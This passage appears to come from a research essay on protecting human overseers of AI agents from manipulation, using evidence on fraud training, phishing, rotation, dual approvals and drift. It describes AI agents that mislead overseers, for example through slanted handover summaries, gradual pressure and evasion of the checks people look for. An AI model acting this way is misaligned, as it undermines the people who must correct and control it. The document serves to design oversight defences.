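Participants in this trial didn't risk any money, and at six months even the group that received a reminder preferred the fraudulent offers to the legitimate ones. The benefits went mostly to people with higher cognitive ability and financial literacy. This is mildly encouraging for overseers, who are probably more like these people than like the other participants.

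A lesson about general tactics might not be the best approach if people resist only the particular scam they have heard about. Scheibe and colleagues (2014) phoned past fraud victims to warn them about either the scam that a caller would later try on them or a different one. According to Burke and colleagues' summary, the warnings increased resistance two to four weeks later, particularly to the scam victims had been warned about. An organisation can't warn overseers about every trick, so it has to rely at least partly on the weaker protection that a warning gives against other tricks.

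### Skill and suspicion

Someone who catches more scams after training may have become better at telling scams from honest messages, or just more suspicious of every message. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of these two changes.

The theory assumes that every message seems suspicious to some degree. Deceptive messages seem more suspicious on average, but there is a lot of overlap, and the reader rejects any message above a certain threshold. A hit is a deceptive message that the reader rejects. A false alarm, or false positive, is an honest message that the reader rejects. Skill, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average deceptive message and the average honest one, in standard deviations:

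d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(80%) is about 0.84. Percentages below 50 give the same values with a minus sign, so z(20%) is about −0.84.

Suppose an overseer rejects 60 percent of manipulative requests and 20 percent of honest ones. Her d′ is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. After a course she rejects 80 percent of the manipulative requests and 40 percent of the honest ones. Her d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, which is still about 1.1. The course has made her more suspicious but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and she could have got the same result by simply deciding to reject more requests.

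In an online experiment in Kenya, Kubilay and colleagues (2023) gave people common tips on spotting phone scams. The tips led people to recognise more scams but also to reject more genuine messages, and did not significantly improve their overall ability to tell the two apart.

Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026), in *Spot the Scam*, found the same pattern among 214 younger and older American adults, who judged 24 emails before training and 24 after. One group read a list of warning signs, such as misspellings, urgency and requests to click a link, and then had to find them in three scam emails. By contrast, the training in Robb and Wendel's *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams* increased skill. Trainees judged three fake and three genuine messages, learned the right answer after each one, and saw which clues they should have checked. The d′ values below are rough because they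 come from group averages.

| | Scams caught | Honest messages rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberts and colleagues, before practice | 70% | 41% | 0.8 |
| Alberts and colleagues, after practice | 81% | 54% | 0.8 |
| Robb and Wendel, no training | 68% | 33% | 0.9 |
| Robb and Wendel, after practice | 74% | 25% | 1.3 |

The most likely reason for the difference is that Robb and Wendel's trainees also practised on genuine messages. Many genuine emails contain a link and a deadline, and someone who has practised only on scams has had no chance to learn which warning signs also appear in genuine messages. This is an inference, because the two studies also differed in their emails, participants and timing.

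In the first study, the trainees' confidence also rose from 7.3 to 7.7 on a ten-point scale, although their skill did not change. A course like that would leave overseers more confident in their ability but no better at the job.

Alberts and colleagues argue that the extra caution may still protect people, and sometimes they will be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 requests from an AI agent are manipulative. If an overseer goes from rejecting 60 percent of manipulative requests and 20 percent of honest ones to rejecting 80 and 40 percent, they catch two more manipulative requests and wrongly reject 198 more honest ones. That is worthwhile if missing one manipulative request does more harm than 99 false alarms, which is plausible when the agent wants to release a model but not when it wants to rename a file. But an organisation that wants more caution can ask overseers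 for it without running a course.

Teaching people accurate signs of lying doesn't necessarily help either. Stanley and Webster (2019), in *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, taught about 150 older adults facial signs of deception, verbal signs, or no signs. Both trained groups got better at recognising the signs, but the people who learned the facial signs became less accurate at detecting lies, while the untrained group improved.

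### How far practice carries over

Robb and Wendel's training took about four and a half minutes. Participants who only read tips or an existing Social Security Administration warning did no better than those with no training. Practice may have helped because it taught people an action to take. In a later test with a realistic email program, trained participants opened the technical details of emails about twice as often as untrained ones.

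The benefit carried over to fake messages from other organisations, such as Amazon, but not to text messages, which makes sense because checking an email's technical details doesn't help with a text. Similarly, an overseer who has learned to question an agent's written reports may have learned little about questioning its code comments.

The benefit also faded quickly. People who took the test about three and a half days after training got 1.1 more answers right out of 12 than the untrained group. After about eleven and a half days, the gain was 0.56. In a separate test four weeks after training, the gain was no longer statistically significant. Participants partly chose when to take the tests, so these figures are only a rough guide to how fast the benefit faded.

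DeLiema, Robb and Wendel (2025) ran a second trial with emails, websites and letters. *Yes, You Can be Trained to Detect Imposter Scams*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that interactive practice again worked better than written tips and did not make people distrust genuine messages. The benefit declined after two weeks.

### Disappointing results outside the laboratory

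In these trials, participants knew they were taking a test. Education has done worse when researchers measured what people did in ordinary life. Jensen and colleagues (2024) tested a warning on 11,447 Danish bank customers and found no effect.

Fraud is rare enough that even a trial of this size could miss a useful effect. Suppose half the customers got the warning and 1 percent of the others were defrauded during the study (both figures are invented). There would be about 57 victims in the group without the warning. If the warning prevented a quarter of frauds, there would be about 43 in the group that got it, and a difference of 14 could easily arise by chance. The Danish result is therefore good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a modest one.

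There is more data on phishing, because employers can create the deception themselves. Phishing emails try to get the reader to click on a harmful link or give up a password. Many employers send staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks on the link sees a page of advice. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied this training at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. In monthly rounds over eight months, more than 19,500 employees received imitations from a set of ten. The researchers randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of advice page or to a control group, whose members saw only an error message if they clicked.

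Training reduced the share of people who clicked by only about 2 percentage points. How recently employees had completed their annual security course made no detectable difference.

A likely reason is that few people took in the advice. In a typical exercise, only about 10 percent of staff clicked on the email, so the rest never saw the advice. More than half of visits to the advice pages ended within ten seconds, and people finished the training less than 24 percent of the time. Those who completed an interactive version were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish training may already be more careful.

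Training may even have done harm in an earlier trial of about 14,000 employees over 15 months. Lain and colleagues (2021, *Phishing in Organizations*) showed half of the participants an advice page when they clicked on a simulated phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the other half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, found that the training could make employees overconfident, and that it worked equally well when they received it later, under less time pressure. Ho and colleagues point out that it also worked no better than emails that threatened consequences for failing again. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

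*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports more favourable results. During a year of imitation phishing emails with immediate feedback, the share of employees who fell for them dropped from 8.5 percent in January to 2.8 percent in August. But monthly figures are hard to interpret unless untrained staff get the same emails, because some emails are much more convincing than others. At UC San Diego Health, some emails fooled 1 or 2 percent of staff and others fooled 30 percent, a much larger difference than training made.

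The content of the advice probably matters too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 exercises with 19,341 university employees. Most repeat clicking reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking once also seemed to make people somewhat more likely to click again, especially if the two emails used similar cues. This effect largely disappeared after advice pages that urged people to report suspicious emails or appealed to their emotions. It grew slightly after pages that pointed out the clues in the email. The university did not assign the pages at random, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it favours teaching people what to do over what to look for.

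Overseers will probably get more out of training than these employees did, because checking is an overseer's job, whereas email distracts a nurse from hers. Employers should still find out whether overseers complete the training, since otherwise someone who opens the web page for ten seconds could be counted as trained.

### Warnings during a conversation with an AI

Software could also warn people while an AI system is trying to manipulate them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful goal, such as steering someone towards risky investments. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also labelled replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users could open a label to see the phrase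 in question and an explanation.

People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's goal without the interface and 3.3 points with it. The difference was half a standard deviation, larger than the 0.35 that Smith and colleagues had expected from earlier experiments on forewarning.

Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic it planned to use, and the interface took its labels from that plan, which an overseer would not have. When the researchers tried a language model that read only the conversation, its labels barely agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. An operator who could reliably see a system's plans could block the reply instead of labeling it.

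The study also can't show whether participants got better at spotting manipulation or just became more suspicious, because all of them talked to a manipulative chatbot. The notice alone might have made people discount everything the chatbot told them, and they might have discounted an honest chatbot's claims too. Testing this would require a group that saw similar warnings while talking to an honest chatbot, so that the researchers could count false alarms.

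An organisation might instead give overseers an AI assistant to help them spot deception. This could work well while the assistant is available, but overseers may not learn much from using it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 67 people attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether news pictures and headlines were real, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new ones alone.

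The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, did not change significantly.

The evidence that people failed to improve is stronger than the evidence that they got worse. No comparison group did the same sessions without a chatbot, so boredom or harder items could explain some of the decline, and each person judged only a few items at a time. Still, after a month of being corrected by an AI, people were not visibly better at managing without it. In an exploratory analysis, Rani and colleagues found that people were better at judging fakes on their own, before consulting the chatbot, if it tended to ask them guiding questions, and worse if it gave away the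 answer at the start.

### A training programme for overseers

No trial has tested any part of the following programme on people who oversee AI systems. It is inferred from research on other people and, mostly, other kinds of deception.

Overseers should practise on varied cases. About half should be honest, including some requests that look suspicious. The cases should cover every form in which the system communicates, such as chat messages, reports and code comments, because Robb and Wendel's training did not carry over from emails to texts. The organisation should keep replacing the cases. Wen and colleagues' programming models learned to avoid the common errors that people look for, so a fixed list of warning signs could go out of date with the next model.

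In each case, the overseer should decide what to do and which independent record to check before learning the answer. Overseers who get a case right also need feedback, since they may have been lucky. Those who use an AI assistant at work should judge some cases without it. In the others, the assistant should ask them questions before it offers a verdict.

The decline over eleven days in Robb and Wendel's trial suggests giving overseers a first refresher within two weeks of training, and Burke and colleagues' results suggest repeating the training at least every three months after that. These intervals are guesses, and an organisation should adjust them based on how its own overseers perform.

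An organization can measure whether training works by placing unannounced test cases in overseers' ordinary work. Overseers should know that test cases exist but not when to expect them, and approving one should have no real effect. Some cases should be manipulative and others honest. Managers should then consider both how many manipulative cases overseers catch and how many honest ones they wrongly flag, and treat training as a success only if d′, a measure of how well overseers tell the two apart, rises.

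The results will give only a rough estimate of any one person's ability. Someone who catches 12 of 20 planted deceptions could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 39 to 78 percent. For a team that catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 percent. To find out whether the training works, the organisation could train a randomly chosen half of the team first and give both halves the same test cases.

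Training should probably also make it routine for overseers to respond to an odd request by opening an independent log rather than refusing. A false alarm then takes up only a few minutes.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single messages or short conversations. A planted request can include a false deadline or an invented approval, but it can't easily recreate the experience of working with a system that has been helpful and correct for six months. An overseer could do well on every test and still be too trusting of the system they work with every day.

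## Rotating overseers and adding independent ones

Besides training its overseers, an organisation can rotate them between systems or tasks on a schedule, so that none works with the same system for long. Fraud research gives a reason to try this, since swindlers need weeks of contact to build trust. But rotation has no equivalent for fraud victims, so the evidence on whether it works comes mainly from studies of inspectors, auditors and loan officers.

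### Inspectors who come back

Restaurant inspectors in Florida seem to look harder at places they haven't inspected before. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on their second visit. The comparison accounts for differences in how strict inspectors are.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a smaller difference among auditors who check working conditions in factories. The study analysed nearly 17,000 audits that one auditing firm carried out in 66 countries. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 percent fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of 6.5. Factories also fix problems between audits, and a second audit found 0.9 fewer violations on average than the first, so the researchers compared audits of the same factory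 and adjusted for the number of earlier audits.

Both results are correlations, because nobody assigned the inspectors at random. But the auditing firm chose its teams mostly by language, availability and qualifications to lead, so it probably wasn't sending familiar auditors to the better factories.

A bigger difficulty is that more reported violations don't necessarily mean better inspection. Short and colleagues cite research in which new government inspectors tended to write up everything because they couldn't yet judge which violations mattered. A fresh inspector may catch more real problems, raise more false alarms, or both.

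The factory data also give some reason to value experience. Teams with a longer-serving member found more violations, though each additional year of service added less. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with finding about 0.14 more violations. At that rate, two more courses would roughly offset the drop in violations found when the same auditor is sent back.

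### Loan officers who expect a successor

The best evidence for rotation comes from a multinational bank in Argentina, whose policy was that a loan officer should handle the same company for at most three years. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied the officers' monthly risk ratings of their companies, from 1 (safest) to 5. They compared these ratings with other banks' ratings of the same companies and with later defaults.

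Over the first two years, the officers' ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings and worse at predicting default. By the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. In the third year, when the officers' replacement became likely, their ratings became better at predicting default. By the end of that year, companies rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than companies rated 1.

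This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the three-year date depended on when the officer had taken on the company, not on how the company was doing. The ratings improved even where the bank didn't replace the officer that year, so expecting a successor seems to have been enough. A second set of ratings, calculated by computer from repayment records and accounts, showed no such pattern.

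The officers had good reason to hide bad news. Those who downgraded a company in the third year later managed about 15 percent fewer companies. But if a successor exposed the problem, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. New officers lost nothing by reporting problems in their first six months.

So the bank's officers probably knew more than they reported, and rotation made them more honest. It could do the same for an overseer who suspects that an earlier approval was a mistake and hopes nobody will look. It would do much less for an overseer who believes a false explanation, because that person has no suspicions to report. The benefit would then have to come from the successor's fresh look, and the evidence for that, from restaurants and factories, is weaker.

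Financial auditors have had compulsory rotation for years. Hertzberg and colleagues cited laws in France, Germany, Italy and the United States that require audit firms to change the partner in charge of a client, but wrote that there was not yet empirical evidence that rotation policies of any kind improved incentives. These governments were therefore acting on a plausible theory. Changing the partner also does not change the audit firm's files, its methods or its interest in keeping the client.

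### Bribery experiments and compulsory leave

Rotation has large effects on bribery in the laboratory. In an experiment in Klaus Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999), participants, mostly students, played firms and public officials for 30 rounds. A firm could offer the official a bribe. The official could then make a decision that gave the firm 20 extra points but took 6 from the official and 3 from each of 16 other participants. If the official accepted a bribe, there was a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

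In Abbink's bribery experiment, the average bribe was 44 percent lower when firms met a randomly chosen official each round than when the same pairs stayed together. Officials made the harmful decision in 14.3 percent of rounds with rotation and 43.3 percent without it. The fixed-pair data came from an earlier experiment with the same rules, so Abbink didn't assign people to the two conditions at random.

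Later experiments also found that rotation reduced some forms of corruption. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) found that rotation didn't change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when dealing with strangers.

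An AI system has no bribes to offer, although it does create some goodwill when it saves an overseer hours of tedious work. More importantly, a manipulated overseer, unlike a bribed official, usually doesn't know what she is doing. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much rotation would reduce manipulation.

Employers also use job rotation and compulsory leave against embezzlement, because someone who fills in for an embezzler may notice what is wrong with the books. In ACFE's 2026 data, 27 percent of the organisations had such a policy. Their median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 for those without one, and their frauds lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 12.

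This correlation is only weak evidence that rotation and leave reduce losses, because ACFE found lower losses with all 18 controls it examined. Having a code of conduct was associated with a 50 percent lower median loss, slightly more than the 49 percent for rotation and leave. A code is unlikely to halve losses by itself, so organisations with many controls probably differ in other ways. Larger organisations, for example, were four times as likely as small ones to have rotation or compulsory leave (32 percent against 8).

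These policies also move the possible fraudster rather than the person checking. The closest equivalent would be to give an AI agent's task to a different AI system for a week and check the work for discrepancies. Compulsory leave could be useful for overseers too, because a colleague who covers for two weeks gets a fresh look at the system and nobody loses their job.

### What rotation costs

When an organisation rotates its overseers, it loses some of their knowledge and leaves some of them inexperienced in their new roles. Kotz described the SEC's Madoff teams as relatively inexperienced too. Abbink points out that rotated staff also need more training and work less efficiently while they settle in, but his experiment did not include these drawbacks.

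People who are about to leave may also stop trying. In *Costs of Job Rotation* (2020), Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri studied an Indian bank that moved loan officers to another branch after about three years. Its loans to farmers all ran for twelve months, so officers could tell which ones would fall due after they had left. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected stay were 10 percent more likely to default than earlier loans. The figure was 18 percent for the last three months and 22 percent for the last month.

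The farmers kept no accounts and paid no taxes. If a loan failed, the bank couldn't tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower badly or the second hadn't followed up, so neither had much reason to fear blame. The loans did worse even when the officer unexpectedly stayed on, which suggests that officers had chosen borrowers less carefully. But the bank did have records of past defaults, and officers who were about to leave became less willing to lend to past defaulters.

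Taken with the Argentine results, this suggests that rotation improves work that a successor can check but may worsen other work. This is another reason for overseers to record what they checked before each approval. Keeping the exact rotation date uncertain may also help. Among the Indian loans that passed from one officer to another, those from officers the bank moved ahead of schedule did better, perhaps because these officers had no time to slacken. Bhowal and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since they don't know why the bank moved those officers early.

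Rotation may be weakest at the handover. Suppose an agent has worked on a project for six months and its overseer leaves. The agent may know more about the project than anyone on the team, and the quickest way for the new overseer to catch up is to ask it for a summary. If the agent misled the first overseer, its summary will probably mislead the second. The team may even be worse off than before the rotation if the first overseer was the only person who remembered an odd result from months earlier.

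A log that the AI system can't edit, together with a note from the outgoing overseer, would be a better starting point for the new overseer than the system's account alone. The note should list the system's permissions, any unexplained results, and which facts the outgoing overseer checked personally. It should leave out how trustworthy the outgoing overseer finds the system, because rotation is meant to replace that opinion. The new overseer could then repeat a few of the checks before talking to the system. Permissions could also expire at the handover, so that the new overseer has to decide whether to renew each one.

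### How long an overseer should stay

The best length of stay depends on how fast people learn the job and how fast they lose their independence. In a simple model with invented numbers, an overseer's vigilance after *t* weeks is

(1 − e^(−*t*/*a*)) × e^(−*t*/*b*).

Vigilance here means the share of manipulative requests the overseer catches, compared with someone who knows the job perfectly and has no attachment to the system. The first factor is how much of the job the overseer has learned. If *a* is 4 weeks, the overseer has learned 63 percent of the job after four weeks and 92 percent after ten. The second factor is how much independence the overseer has left. If *b* is 40 weeks, 78 percent is left after ten weeks and 37 percent after forty.

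Vigilance peaks at 0.72 when *t* = *a* × ln(1 + *b*/*a*), which is just under 10 weeks. Overseers should stay past this peak, because each replacement starts with no vigilance. The organisation should maximise average vigilance over the whole stay, so an overseer should leave when their vigilance has dropped to their own average so far. After that, every further week lowers the average. Vigilance drops to that level after about 20 weeks, when the average is 0.61, compared with 0.54 for stays of 10 weeks and 0.49 for stays of a year.

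The assumptions about learning and independence matter more than the exact rotation date, since any stay between 14 and 28 weeks comes within 3 percent of the best average.

| Weeks to learn the job (*a*) | Weeks for independence to fade (*b*) | Peak vigilance | Best length of stay | Average vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | Week 10 | 20 weeks | 0.61 |
| 4 | 200 | Week 16 | 42 weeks | 0.81 |
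| 12 | 40 | Week 18 | 33 weeks | 0.41 |

A 40-week fade may well be too pessimistic. Vigilance would fall by almost half between week 10 and week 40, but in the restaurants and factories, repeat visits lowered the count of violations by far less. If overseers resemble those inspectors, 20 weeks is too short. But an overseer may deal with an agent all day, while an inspector sees a restaurant a few times a year.

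A handover period would help under any of these assumptions. If each new overseer spends the first four weeks watching the old one before taking charge, average vigilance in the first example rises from 0.61 to 0.67 for people who leave after 20 weeks. This requires two people on the job for those four weeks.

To replace the invented numbers, an organisation would need to measure how often overseers catch planted manipulative requests at different points in their stay. It should randomise when each overseer moves, because otherwise the people who stay longest may simply be the best at catching them. If detection fell from 71 percent in week 10 to 37 percent in week 40, about 30 planted requests at each point would probably reveal it. Detecting a decline of 15 percent, similar to the one among restaurant inspectors, would take about 300 at each point. Few teams could run that many alone, so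 companies would have to pool their results.

### Losing the skill to check

The model also assumes that overseers keep what they have learned. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that working with AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

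Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced programmers who trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. They also argue that tired overseers may approve smooth explanations more readily, which would strengthen the effect that Wen and colleagues found when they trained models on human approval.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper without new experiments, and much of the research it cites concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference makes oversight harder, but overseers may still be able to learn, with practice, where a particular agent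 tends to go wrong.

If overseers lose skills when they stop doing the underlying work, moving them from one AI system to another won't be enough, because they still won't be doing that work. Their trust may also carry over to the new system, as it seemed to among the chatbot users Hwang and colleagues studied. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between versions of the same task with and without AI help, and having them regularly do the work by hand. A code reviewer, for example, might spend one week in six writing and debugging programs without AI. This would considerably reduce output, and nobody seems to have measured how much skill it would preserve.

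They also propose planting known errors and giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Tying rotation to performance in this way is sensible in principle. But missing a few errors can be bad luck, so a fixed maximum stay is still useful as a backup.

### Second approvals

Rotation replaces one overseer with another. An organisation can also ask two people to approve the same request, but this helps much less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

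Suppose two reviewers each wrongly approve 10 percent of manipulative requests. The chance that both approve the same one is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the error rate of each reviewer and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, *r* is zero and both reviewers fail 1 percent of the time. If *r* is 0.5, both fail 5.5 percent of the time.

In the second case, a request that has fooled the first reviewer has a 55 percent chance of fooling the second. A much less skilled second reviewer would be more useful if their errors were independent of the first reviewer's. Such a reviewer could miss 30 percent of manipulative requests and still bring the joint failure rate down to 3 percent.

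Reviewers who are kept apart can still make the same errors. Suppose one manipulative request in ten is convincing enough to fool everybody, and the others fool nobody. Each reviewer is then wrong about 10 percent of the manipulative requests, and they are all wrong about the same ones. To make their errors more independent, they need different evidence. If the first reviewer reads the agent's explanation, the second could ignore it and look at the log, or rerun the test. They should also have different backgrounds and shouldn't both rely on the same AI assistant.

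The second reviewer should also judge without knowing the first verdict, because an existing approval makes it tempting to skim. Each reviewer may otherwise assume the other has done the careful reading, much as the Indian loan officers could each leave a bad loan for the other to catch. It would help to make each reviewer responsible for a separate check, such as confirming that the backup exists or that the security team gave permission.

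Requiring a second approval also blocks more honest requests, especially when the reviewers are independent. If each of two reviewers rejects 20 percent of honest requests and either can block one, they will block 36 percent if their errors are independent and 28 percent if their errors correlate at 0.5. This is a reason to require second approvals only for actions that are hard to undo.

These figures are all invented. An organisation could estimate the real correlation by giving pairs of reviewers the same planted requests and counting how often both fail.

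### Assessors inside AI companies

Two AI companies have recently brought in outsiders to observe them closely. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its own employees'. It compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

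Close access addresses one of the worst problems in the Madoff and Wirecard cases, where the watchdogs saw mostly what the company chose to show them. But it also puts assessors in daily contact with the people and systems they judge. They will make friends, come to share the company's assumptions and depend on its goodwill for answers. The factory audits suggest that dependence matters at least as much as familiarity. Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. That was twice the difference found when an auditor returned to a factory. An embedded assessor that needs a developer's cooperation to keep its access could face similar pressure, whoever pays its salaries.

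OpenAI's four assessors each work within an agreed scope. If the scopes don't overlap, each question gets only one outside answer. It would be worth having two of the groups examine the most important questions separately, from raw records, before they see each other's drafts. METR also works at both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect its reports on both.

Rotation would take up a lot of assessors' time here, because an outsider may need months to learn how an AI company works. If assessors need 12 weeks to learn the job and their independence fades over 40 weeks, the best length of stay in the model is 33 weeks. A team of six could replace one member every five or six weeks, so that newcomers learn the job from other assessors and not from the company. Those assessors may already trust the company too much, so someone who has never worked there should read the evidence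 before the team publishes its conclusions.

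## Detecting gradual manipulation

An overseer who works with the same AI system for months may approve requests in June that they would have refused in January, even though no single approval looked like a mistake. Drift is this kind of change in an overseer's judgment, where each step is too small to notice. Manipulation can cause it, but so can boredom, a heavier workload or a good reason to trust the system more. An organisation therefore has to detect the change and then find out what caused it.

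### Do people miss slow changes?

The best-known experiment on this question is in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). Its 76 participants, mostly students, reviewed estimates of the money in a jar of pennies. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid more. But one in ten approvals was checked at random, and participants lost $5 if the estimate was too far off.

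Each jar held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the rest, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round eleven. From then on, both groups saw the same estimates. People who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 percent of these inflated estimates, compared with 24 percent for people who had seen the jump. A second study with 74 people found a similar gap, 43 percent compared with 12 percent.

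A direct replication did not confirm these penny-jar results, which is reason enough not to rely on them. Max Bazerman, who took part, reported the failed replication in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. He no longer stands by the paper's claims, and he never had the raw data. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, had earlier reported evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino co-wrote. She denies the allegations.

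Other evidence is less direct. Gino and Bazerman cite vision research by Simons, who found that people often fail to notice gradual changes in front of them. *The Slippery Slope* (2015), by a different team, studied people's own cheating. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, people whose opportunities to cheat grew gradually cheated at twice the rate of the others. An overseer might similarly progress from skipping one small check to skipping most of them. But neither finding shows that overseers miss slow changes in someone else's conduct. That idea is plausible, but there isn't much good evidence for it.

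### Judgments that depend on recent cases

There is better evidence that people judge a case by comparing it with others they have seen recently. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 percent. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the judgments of students who saw a steady mix did not change.

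Six more studies, with 22 to 91 students each, tested how robust the shift was. It still occurred when students were told that blue dots would become rarer, and when they were asked to be consistent. It also occurred when the five most consistent people were promised a $10 bonus, though the bonus seems to have reduced it. In the study closest to oversight, 84 students played ethics reviewers. As clearly unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the borderline ones.

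Judgments shifted by a similar amount whether the number of blue dots fell suddenly or gradually, so these studies don't show that slow change is especially hard to notice. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, students called fewer borderline dots blue. By analogy, if an agent makes more and more questionable requests, an overseer may start to see borderline ones as normal.

Attempts to repeat the dot study have had mixed results. Lyu, Levari and colleagues found the same shift in 51 people online in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021). But when people learned after each dot whether they had been right, the shift reversed, and they called fewer borderline dots blue as blue became rare. Lukas Röseler reported in March 2026 on FORRT, a site for research on replication, that he had reproduced the original analysis, but that a student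 he supervised had failed to replicate the first study with online participants. Albrecht and Spektor point out in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that in related studies the effect appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's. The effect is probably real, but it depends on the circumstances.

To explain the reversal, Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they keep answering "no" and become readier to say "yes", while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more reluctant to say it. In both cases their threshold moved, but their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed. This fits older research with feedback, such as a simulated airport search by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed a much larger share of the weapons when 2 percent of bags contained one than when half of them did.

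Overseers mostly hear about their false alarms, because somebody complains when they refuse an honest request, but usually nothing visible happens when they approve a manipulative one. This should push them towards approving borderline requests. Nobody seems to have tested this on overseers, but the effect would gradually make them more lenient even if the AI system did nothing to cause it.

### Why checking each message misses a long con

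Software doesn't get used to things as people do, but the three filters that Gressel and colleagues tested still failed to detect romance baiting because each message looked harmless. A language model wrote the 250 test dialogues from a scammer's playbook. Each dialogue covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and counted as flagged if any message triggered the filter. The filters flagged 2.0, 18.8 and 1.6 percent of the dialogues, but all of these flags were mistakes. For example, one filter classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

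One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, did well on blunter frauds, catching 97.6 percent of fake tax demands and 75.6 percent of scams in which a buyer pretends to have overpaid and wants the difference back. The other two, designed mainly for toxic language, caught none of either. The romance-baiting dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money, so the test can't show whether Llama Guard would have caught the investment pitch, which comes only after the victim trusts the swindler.

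Making the filter stricter would not help much. At 40 messages a day, a week-long conversation contains 280 messages. If a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, it will flag about 94 percent of harmless conversations of that length at least once.

Adding up weak signs over time works better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a swindler asks for slightly more than before on 30 percent of days, and an honest friend does so on 15 percent. One such day only doubles the odds of a scam, which is far too little to accuse anyone. Over 60 days, the swindler would average 18 such days and the friend 9. If the days are independent, a rule that flags anyone with 14 or more catches 90 percent of swindlers and wrongly flags 6 percent of friends.

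### Detection across whole conversations

Gressel and colleagues recommend software that looks for patterns over the course of a conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. Derakhshan and colleagues (2021) had earlier used a similar approach to identify telephone fraud accurately. They looked for sets of phrases that together achieve the scammer's goal, although each might be innocent by itself.

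*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) describes a language model trained to imitate scammers. During a conversation, the model predicts what a scammer would write next, and the user compares this with the actual reply. A close match suggests a scam, and the user also sees a running score. Tan and colleagues report that the system made people better at detecting scams, especially fake job offers. They also found that the people most at risk were often the least willing to accept an AI's help, so some of them may ignore its warnings just as they ignore warnings from a relative.

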